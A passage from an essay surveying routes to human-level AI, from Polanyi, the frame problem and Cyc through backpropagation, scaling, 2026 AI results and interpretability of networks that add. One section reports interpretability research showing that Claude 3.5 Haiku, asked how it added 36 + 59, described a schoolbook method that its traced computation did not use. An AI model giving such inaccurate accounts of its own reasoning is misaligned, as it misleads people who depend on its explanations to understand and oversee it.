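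Polanyi thought that this tacit knowledge separates people from computers. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, argues that recent AI strongly supports Polanyi's account of how people know things, because neural networks model thought and language better than explicit rules did. That seems right, but the success of neural networks also counts against Polanyi's distinction between people and computers, since they run on ordinary computers. Lowney instead distinguishes living systems from mechanical ones.

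The skills that people find easiest are often the hardest to program. Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox. Arithmetic is an extreme case. In 1873 William Shanks published pi to 707 decimal places after years of calculating by hand, but everything after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion places, yet no computer of the time could reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs.

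Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for perhaps a billion years, but abstract thought for less than 100,000. People therefore see and walk without noticing how, whereas they do long division slowly, in steps they can report. His explanation is hard to test, but it fits the early record. Most early successes were on what Roitblat calls well-structured problems, which have a definite test for a solution and a fixed set of states and moves. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs to solve such problems, predicted that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future". But in most everyday problems, someone first has to decide what the possible moves are.

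### What an action leaves unchanged

Even the knowledge people can state is hard to write down, because there is so much of it. One reason is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified and named in 1969. McCarthy's note *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) defines it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs".

Suppose that a program has two rules: painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Somebody paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because under these rules moving a chair could change its colour. The programmer has to add that moving doesn't change colour and that painting doesn't change position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a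 program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these extra rules, nearly all of them too obvious for people to mention. With 200 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 200,000 rules.

The natural remedy is a general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. But in classical logic a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion, so the rule cannot allow for exceptions that nobody has listed yet, such as moving the chair into a vat of paint. Researchers invented logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions, but these had other problems. In one famous example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. A logic that assumes as few changes as possible was meant to imply that he dies. But a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives involves just as few changes, so the logic did not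 imply either outcome.

Later logics solved this too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The wider problem of working out which facts are relevant remains. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it must update its record of where the cup and any spoon in it are. If it knows as much as a person, it cannot check every fact after every movement, so it must consider only the relevant ones. But relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. A programmer can write rules for recognising the task, but these must also pick out relevant features, which depend on a still wider context. Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

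One reply is that people also overlook spoons, so a robot need not be perfect. This lowers the standard, but the programmer still has to decide what the robot may ignore. People can decide what to ignore, so there must be a mechanism for it, but it may not resemble a list of rules.

### Dreyfus's criticism and its fate

Dreyfus began his attack in 1965 with a report for the RAND Corporation that compared AI to alchemy. He argued that experts respond to whole situations instead of applying rules, and that their skills come from practice and from having a body. Many AI researchers resented his criticism and were delighted when a chess program beat him in 1967.

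Dreyfus was much better at explaining why rules would fail than at predicting what computers would never do. According to Lowney (2026) in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on human skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars rely heavily on trained networks to recognise pedestrians and predict what they will do, so programmers did not have to write those skills out. Dreyfus was largely right that people cannot spell out such skills, but he wrongly assumed that a computer needs instructions for the skill itself, when instructions for learning it may be enough. He later took neural networks more seriously, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs.

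### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that programs lacked common sense because nobody had written enough of it down. In 1984 he started Cyc, the largest attempt to write it down. He expected that once his staff had entered enough by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading.

Lenat (1995) gives typical entries from Cyc. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books seldom state such things because every reader knows them. To find them, Cyc's staff examined random pieces of text and asked what the writer had taken for granted. If somebody leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is wet, "its" refers to the horse, but if "its roof" is wet, "its" refers to the barn. To work this out, Cyc needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

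Cyc's staff made each fact as general as they could before entering it. Writing a separate rule for each pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, such as "no moose is a mouse", would take about a hundred million rules. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and the single rule that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

A second component, the inference engine, draws conclusions from these entries. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how it could work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

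1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children. So the parent loves the girl.
2. The girl has never walked before, and taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what. So the parent knows what the girl has accomplished.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy. So the parent is smiling.

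To find this argument, the program assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. It can then give the whole chain as its explanation, which is an advantage over a trained network. But each rule is only usually true, so long arguments can be unreliable. If every step in a hundred-step argument held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers the arguments that use more specific rules.

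Speed was a greater difficulty. Cyc's logical language can express almost anything that people say, including statements about what one person hopes another believes, but no known general method reasons quickly in a language that expressive. The engineers therefore wrote shortcuts for particular kinds of problem, about 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains of location, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. The general method remained as a last resort until the team noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. So the staff had to write down how to think about many subjects as well as the facts about them. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided reasoning through so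 many steps, and turned the answer into another shortcut.

Lenat's estimate of the number of rules needed for common sense rose from one million to two million and then four million. Asked why in *CYC-O*, a 1994 WIRED interview, he said that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that 20 to 40 million more items had to be added over the next decade. The essayist Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

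This is close to the effort Turing imagined, which was sixty workers for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. But Cyc is probably longer than he expected. Written in logic, the rule that people love their children takes about fifty characters, or 400 binary digits. Thirty million rules of that length would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ binary digits, twelve times his estimate for the whole program.

Cyc did find practical uses. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company selling it described working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies from requests in ordinary English. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain linked a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It implied that patients would have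 slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in their records. These results are useful, but specialised software might have achieved them without any everyday knowledge.

Liu concluded that Cyc "has failed", because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Lenat and Marcus were more positive, but they admitted that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that chatbots were faster and better at conversation. They proposed combining the two, so that Cyc could check a language model's statements. They also conceded that it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, which is the same point Polanyi made.

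Cyc is only one project, so it cannot show that nobody could write common sense down. Its owners also never entered it in the public tests researchers use to compare AI systems. A different logic might have worked better. More staff would be less likely to have helped, since Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total.

### Hand-designed and learned programs on the same task

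The 2012 ImageNet contest provides a more direct comparison. Programs had five guesses at which of a thousand categories a photograph belonged to. Most entrants used features that people had designed, such as counts of edges in different directions, and trained only the final step from features to category. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton instead trained a network, later known as AlexNet, to find its own features. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the pictures, or 16.4 per cent without extra training pictures, while the runner-up was wrong on 26.2 per cent. The year before, the winning error had fallen by only about two and a half points, from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent.

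In Go, the best programs before 2016 combined search with patterns that people had largely designed by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, won 494 of 495 games against these programs. AlphaGo also searched ahead, so this result alone does not show how much the learning contributed. But one of its networks, choosing moves without search, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

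In 2017 DeepMind tested whether learning from human games helped a Go program. It trained one network to predict experts' moves and another of the same design, AlphaGo Zero, only by self-play. The first predicted experts' moves better, but the second was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence that imitating human judgement can hold a program back, at least in a game where a computer can play as many practice games as needed and the winner is always clear.

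The clearest early comparison for language is a 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation, run by the American standards institute NIST. SYSTRAN, a company that had been refining hand-written translation rules since 1968, scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's system, which had learned from existing translations, scored 0.51. The scale, BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words match those in human translations, which favours systems that learn from such translations. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU with human judgements of translations from French and found that it greatly understated SYSTRAN's quality. The 2005 gap therefore exaggerates the advantage of learning. But learned systems continued to improve, and in 2016 SYSTRAN itself introduced translation by neural network.

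Learned programs later did well on the kind of common sense that Cyc's staff had tried to write down. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences like the one about the horse and the barn, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In 2019 a language model was given extra training on similar sentences, but no explicit list of facts such as which animals have heads. It answered 90 per cent of a standard set correctly, slightly below what people manage.

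### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, drew a general conclusion from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built their own understanding of the task into their programs. This helped at first and pleased the researchers, but then progress slowed, and eventually a general method that improves as computers get faster did much better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit in this way. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thought that researchers should build in only the ability to discover that complexity.

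The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity was still involved, but in different places. Engineers had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and people had collected and labelled the photographs. Roitblat makes a similar point about recent models. He lists seventeen things that people supply, from the number of layers to the wording of the request, and one that the machine does, which is adjusting the parameters.

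These objections are correct, but they do not show that people can write thought out by hand. Together, Roitblat's design choices take up little space compared with the parameters, and most of them concern learning in general rather than what a cat looks like. The objections do show that "general" is a matter of degree. When people already have a complete short rule, as they do for Nim, making a network rediscover it would be wasteful. Sutton also chose his examples after the fact. Deep Blue, for instance, fits his pattern only partly, because it relied on hand-refined rules as well as fast search.

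Sutton does not regard large language models as a clear case of the lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of building in human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, training on human text would eventually prove as limiting as training on expert games was in Go.

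### Whether large programs drown in their own faults

Jerry Ravetz, another commentator on Bostrom's 2003 article, objected on more practical grounds that anyone who knew how badly large computer systems malfunction would soon give up "fantasies" about machines getting smarter and smarter. As Bostrom summarises the argument, faster computers run more complex software, whose bulk and errors cancel the gain.

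Bostrom replied that this applies at best to hand-written AI, and only partly, since that kind of AI was still making some progress. Hand-written programs tend to fail completely when something is slightly wrong. Brains work reliably although their neurons are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly arranged, so a program modelled on the brain could tolerate errors too.

Later work on trained networks supports him. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about 89 per cent of AlexNet's connections and, after retraining the rest, found no loss of accuracy. Few hand-written programs would still work after losing nine-tenths of their instructions, even with some repair. But networks that tolerate damage can still have faults. Even undamaged image networks make errors that no person would, and the code that trains and runs them has bugs like any other software. Ravetz was right that complexity makes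 software harder to build, as Cyc's experience with larger teams suggests, but he gave no reason to think that it always cancels the gains.

The attempt to write thought by hand probably didn't fail because the program would have been too long. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, which at 32 binary digits each is 1.9 × 10⁹ digits, about twice Turing's estimate. Sixty people writing a thousand digits a day could have copied them in 88 years, but in 1950 nobody could have told them which numbers to write. The record of these attempts is therefore strong evidence against getting a human-level program by asking people how they think. It is much weaker evidence against training one or copying a brain, since neither requires anyone to put that knowledge into words.

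## Programs found by training, and how far they are understood

Training avoids the problem that made hand-written programs fail, because people supply examples and a way to score the program's output instead of describing how to do the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) remarks that people invented deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, because such descriptions are hard to write.

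### One training step

Training repeats one small adjustment a great many times. A network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, can illustrate this. It multiplies its input by *a*, then multiplies the result by *b*. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 2.

1. Run the network. The middle value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 1 × 1 = 1.
2. Measure the error, which trainers call the loss. If the loss is the square of the gap between the output and the correct answer, it is 1.
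3. Work backwards from the output to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. This is backpropagation. The slope is −2 for *b* and −4 for *a*, so increasing either would reduce the loss, and increasing *a* would reduce it twice as fast.
4. Change each parameter by its slope times a small number, the learning rate, in the direction that reduces the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, *b* rises to 1.1 and *a* to 0.7.

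The output is now 1.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.54, and the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.21.

A trainer could also find the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time and running the network again, but a network with a billion parameters would need a billion runs for every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes together, using about twice the computation of a single run.

A language model learns by the same kind of step. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next in the text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers.

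Meta released one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024 with an unusually detailed description. The table separates what people wrote or collected from what training found.

| Part | Where it comes from | In Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | People design it | 126 layers, in a few hundred lines of code |
| Objective | People choose it | Give a high probability to the next token |
| Data | People collect and filter them | 15.6 trillion tokens |
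| Learning rule | People write it | A refined version of the step above, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in all |
| Parameters | Training finds them | 405 billion numbers |

At sixteen binary digits each, the parameters come to about 6.5 × 10¹² digits. Turing's sixty workers would have needed almost 300,000 years to copy these out, and a few days to copy out the code that people wrote.

Meta then trained the model further on examples of good answers and on people's choices between answers. Since 2024 the leading laboratories have added long periods of training by reward, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

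### Backpropagation since 1998

In 1998 Bostrom did not expect backpropagation to work for networks as large as today's. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but that "it doesn't scale well", because training time tends to rise dramatically with the number of neurons. AlexNet, trained with backpropagation in 2012, had about 650,000 neurons. Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.7 million, counting only the units that most resemble the neurons of older networks.

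Bostrom was right that the computation required rises steeply. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a larger network needs more text to make good use of its size. A network ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, therefore takes a hundred times the computation. The fastest computer of December 1997 would have needed about 800,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. But more and faster chips can eventually supply a hundredfold increase in computation, unlike the exponential increase needed to search through every program.

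Networks with many layers had a separate problem, which more computing power could not solve. The error signal passes back through every layer, and if each layer halved it, the signal would be about 10³⁸ times weaker after 126 layers. Engineers dealt with this partly by choosing the size of the random starting parameters more carefully. They also let each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which gives the error signal a direct path back.

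Researchers then found that larger networks improved predictably. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls as a fixed power of the model's size, of its training data and of the computation used to train it. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. This regularity gave laboratories a reason to pay for much larger networks, but it does not let them predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

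Backpropagation requires feedback on whether each output neuron's value was too high or too low. Bostrom's other doubt was where such detailed feedback would come from outside specialised tasks, but ordinary text turned out to supply it. Llama has about 128,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. After each token in the training data, the token that actually comes next shows that its output should have been higher and all the others lower.

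Rewards can also supply feedback. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and the trainer raises the probability of every choice the model made in the successful attempts. One mark on a final answer thus provides an error signal for thousands of outputs. The method works best when a computer can do the marking, so Bostrom's doubt still partly applies to tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as success.

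### What trained systems could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

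The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code exactly matches the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

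No human-readable version of the proof exists. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics protested that no human being could reasonably claim to understand such a document, and doubted that any mathematician could be certain the proof was correct. The Lean checks answered that doubt within hours, but they did not explain the proof.

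People also contributed. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which described Alpöge's work as months of repeated attempts under expert guidance. By contrast, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which its models had produced from a single prompt.

Another result from that autumn did lead to human understanding. The problem 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and after decades without a substantial improvement, many researchers assumed that none was possible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that Claude discovered, which takes about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. The method has little practical use, because for a million numbers it saves only about 1 per cent, before any overheads. But it refutes an assumption on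 which computer scientists had based many other results.

Earlier work had shown how to turn 3SUM into the task of finding certain entries in the product of two large tables of numbers. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry, including those that aren't needed. Claude modified a 1982 algorithm to skip operations that serve only the unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this idea with other formulas, without success. They worked to understand Claude's version, then simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

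Laboratories announce the famous problems their models solve, so those problems are a selected sample. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a better idea of ordinary work. It estimates how often the company's agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, finish research assignments without human help. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

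### Remaining weaknesses, and whether this is human-level

The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Nguyen (2026) calls such unevenness "jagged intelligence" in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. One of his examples is an error that became famous in 2024, when models capable of advanced mathematics kept answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Newer models have largely stopped making that mistake, but it is still hard to predict which office tasks they will fail from the ones they can do.

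Two other weaknesses come from training. Networks tend to lose some of what they have learned when they train on new data, so a model cannot simply keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Networks also need far more data than people. Somebody who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years meets about 220 million words, and Llama 3.1 405B trained on roughly 50,000 times as many.

Experts disagree about what to call such systems. Nguyen quotes a group who wrote in 2023 that GPT-4, a much weaker model than those of 2026, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks language models are intelligent and understand what they say. Another pioneer, Yann LeCun, has said that current systems are less smart than a household cat, because they neither plan well nor understand the world. Other critics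 regard intelligence as the ability to do much with few resources, so they see large models, which need an enormous number of parameters, as capable but not intelligent. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the news site The Decoder reported that a growing number of researchers saw the language-model approach as a dead end and wanted new architectures.

Nguyen suggests that these people are judging different things, such as performance, reasoning or efficiency, under a single name. That explains much of the dispute but not all of it. LeCun's remark that the systems cannot reason well is a claim about performance, and it is less plausible now than when he made it. Even a system that is only a "decoy" in van Rooij and colleagues' sense can produce a valid proof. The complaints about efficiency and learning on the job remain more plausible.

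The software problem requires human-level performance in every area, and OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents had not reached it by October 2026. A competent researcher would also fail at some four-hour tasks, but presumably at fewer than half. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying people are "still central to AI development". The same agents were better than nearly everyone at other intellectual work, and their success rate had doubled in seven months, so the shortfall may not last.

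### A found algorithm: adding on a clock

The parameters of a trained network amount to a program, and in a few small cases researchers have worked out what that program does. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network of about 227,000 parameters that had learned to add on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and could answer the rest correctly.

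A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network used trigonometry:

1. Turn each number into a direction. If the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The network represents each direction by its cosine and sine.
2. Add the angles by combining these values. One of the rules it uses is cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and there is a similar one for sines. The result is a direction of 477.9 degrees, which is the same as 117.9.
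3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its direction and this one. The number 37 lies at 117.9 degrees, so it scores 1, the maximum.

On this circle the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 for a slightly noisy network to tell the two apart. The network therefore used five circles with the numbers in different orders. On one of them, each number lies 133.8 degrees from the next, so 38 scores −0.69. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total.

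Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. The network could no longer add without the waves that the account relies on, but it worked well without the rest. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the algorithm as completely understandable. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for parameters with which an even simpler network solves the problem, so people understand that program well enough to write it without training.

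The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all the others. Much later, its score on the others rose quickly, a delayed success that researchers call "grokking". The trigonometric method had already been growing inside the network for thousands of steps while that score was still poor. The score improved once training had removed the memorised answers, which had been masking the general method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the change to a penalty that the trainers had placed on large parameters. Memorising more sums requires larger parameters, while the general method can handle all the sums without them.

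Similar networks can learn a different method for the same sums. Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed some details of the design and got networks that used a method they called the "pizza" algorithm. It places both numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them. The direction of this point from the centre indicates the sum. But if the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, the point is close to the centre and the signal is weak, so the network needs other circles to determine the answer. In Nanda's network the strength of the signal does not depend on how far apart the numbers are. This difference lets researchers tell which method a network uses even when both methods get every sum right.

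Whether these count as two algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Newer studies support the idea that circles and waves suit the problem unusually well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that each neuron in a trained network settles on a single frequency, which corresponds to one of the circles. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network learned to add numbers shown as pictures, again using trigonometric identities.

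### How Claude adds two numbers

Large language models are much harder to analyse, because each neuron usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. To address this, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second, more readable network in 2025 to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second network's units, called features, mostly respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others while the model answered a question.

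One question was 36 + 59, and the model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the answer at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits. The model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure when they traced the model's computation. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but learned to add by having its answers corrected, and nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method. A trained system's account of how it thinks is therefore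 unreliable.

The last-digit features were active in sums and also when the model computed the year of a journal volume from its number, which requires adding that number to the year the journal began. So the model had not simply stored the answers to school exercises.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three smaller language models in the same year and described their addition differently. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line with several circles, and concluded that the models add by a version of Nanda's clock method. The line could correspond to Anthropic's path for rough size and the circles to its path for last digits. But the two groups used different models and tools, and nobody has shown that their accounts describe the same algorithm.

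### How much of a network researchers can explain

There is no agreed measure of how much of a network's behaviour an explanation covers. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were the successes, and even these captured only part of what the model was doing. When they ran the readable stand-in for a smaller language model by itself, it predicted the same next token as that model about half the time. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

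One response is to train networks that are easier to read. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the connections were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, and in some cases the researchers could follow every connection. But these models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary models to reach the same level of ability, so nobody could afford to build a leading model this way.

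Simon and colleagues observe that researchers in this field have divided into an ambitious camp, which still hopes for a full scientific explanation of trained networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mainly wants to intervene in particular cases. They say that the field remains largely qualitative and that its basic terms have no agreed definitions. Nobody has defined precisely what a feature is, for example, or shown when a network's behaviour must break down into separate parts that a person could study one at a time.

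### The state of the theory

A theory of deep learning could explain why training produces the networks it does. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging, but acknowledge that little of it exists yet. Engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. No theory can predict from the data and the network's design how fast loss will fall as the network grows. Nobody knows why some versions of the learning rule work better than others, or how to describe mathematically the structure in photographs and text that makes them learnable.

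Trained networks are hard to understand because billions of parameters interact. Researchers know the exact equation for every training step and can record every parameter at every moment, which neuroscientists cannot do for a brain. Simon and colleagues compare a network to a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict without following each molecule, and they offer five kinds of evidence that networks have similar regularities.

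The two-parameter network above is a small deep linear network, one that only multiplies and adds. Mathematicians can calculate exactly how larger ones change during training under certain starting conditions, and these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple rules before complicated ones.

Other results come from imagining networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Such a network may fit the data while its internal features hardly change, or it may develop new features, depending on how the size of the starting parameters shrinks as the layers widen. Real, finite networks show both kinds of behaviour.

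The third kind of evidence is a practical benefit of this work. Engineers used to search again for a good learning rate whenever they enlarged a network. With the right scaling rules, they can now choose one on a small network and use it on a much larger one.

The fourth kind consists of simple laws that researchers found by measurement, such as Kaplan's. Another concerns the curvature of the loss. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at once with learning rate *r*, the curvature usually climbs to about 2/*r* and stays there. This is surprising because training on a simple parabola fails if the curvature is above 2/*r*. On a parabola with curvature *s*, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − *rs*. If *s* is greater than 2/*r*, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last. In a network, the curvature stops climbing because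 the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but theorists cannot yet explain why it climbs in realistic networks.

Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and as language models improve, their internal representations grow more similar to those of vision models. If this convergence is real, a theory of one network would apply to many. However, how similar two networks appear depends on the measure used, and researchers have not agreed on one. Networks can also reach identical answers by different methods, as the pizza algorithm shows.

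Sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is reasonable, though it would be equally true if no theory were possible. They answer the complaint that theorists understand only toy systems by saying that partial theories, such as the one about learning rates, are already useful. They also agree with critics that the field needs a theory of data, alongside the kind of theory they are defending.

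Their reply to another objection, that AI will understand itself before people do, has become harder to defend since they published it in April 2026. They thought it unlikely that AI would solve the theory of deep learning in isolation, and expected experts to stay involved. The 3SUM result fits that expectation well. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that an expert might guide an AI system to a correct theory of deep learning that is too long for anyone to read.

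A complete theory of the kind they hope for would predict overall quantities, such as how the loss falls, but would not describe how a particular model adds 36 and 59. They compare such a theory to physics, and the study of individual mechanisms to biology. Nguyen adds that current predictions about deep learning rarely hold beyond closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

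Bostrom's bottom-up route required people to learn the brain's basic principles before building the program. Training has largely reversed this order. Nanda and colleagues explained one trained network almost completely, but it has fewer than a millionth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which is itself far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines also came before the science of heat. Engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their limits in 1824, whereas AlexNet won the ImageNet contest only fourteen years ago.

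## What is known of the brain's learning rules and starting structure

The trained networks of 2026 learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had called biologically unrealistic. His bottom-up route would instead use the brain's learning rules, starting from a structure like an infant's brain. The difficulty depends on how many rules there are and how much of the structure evolution had to specify in detail.

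### Bostrom's case for simple principles

In 1998 Bostrom began with a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949, under which a synapse becomes stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The rule needs no teacher, because everything it depends on happens at the synapse. Bostrom doubted that it could explain all human learning, such as how people store structured facts in long-term memory. He expected to have to add learning from reward, and perhaps some undiscovered rules. But he thought there might be as few as two or three rules in total, and that neuroscientists were close to knowing them.

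Bostrom worried more about the starting structure, because the bottom-up route could be hopeless if each human ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit. He thought this unlikely, mainly because of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does most high-level thinking. It has similar layers, neurons and connections throughout, even in different species. When an infant loses part of it, other parts can often take over, and young cortex can learn to handle a different sense from its usual one. He did not claim that the whole brain is this flexible, since people who lose the hippocampus, an older structure, can no longer learn new facts or remember new events.

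He also argued that evolution had too little time to build many circuits found only in humans. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. Their genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters, about half of which changed on the human side, and most of those changes probably do nothing. This is a good reason to think the specifically human part of the design is small. But a machine would also need whatever useful structure people share with other apes, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine.

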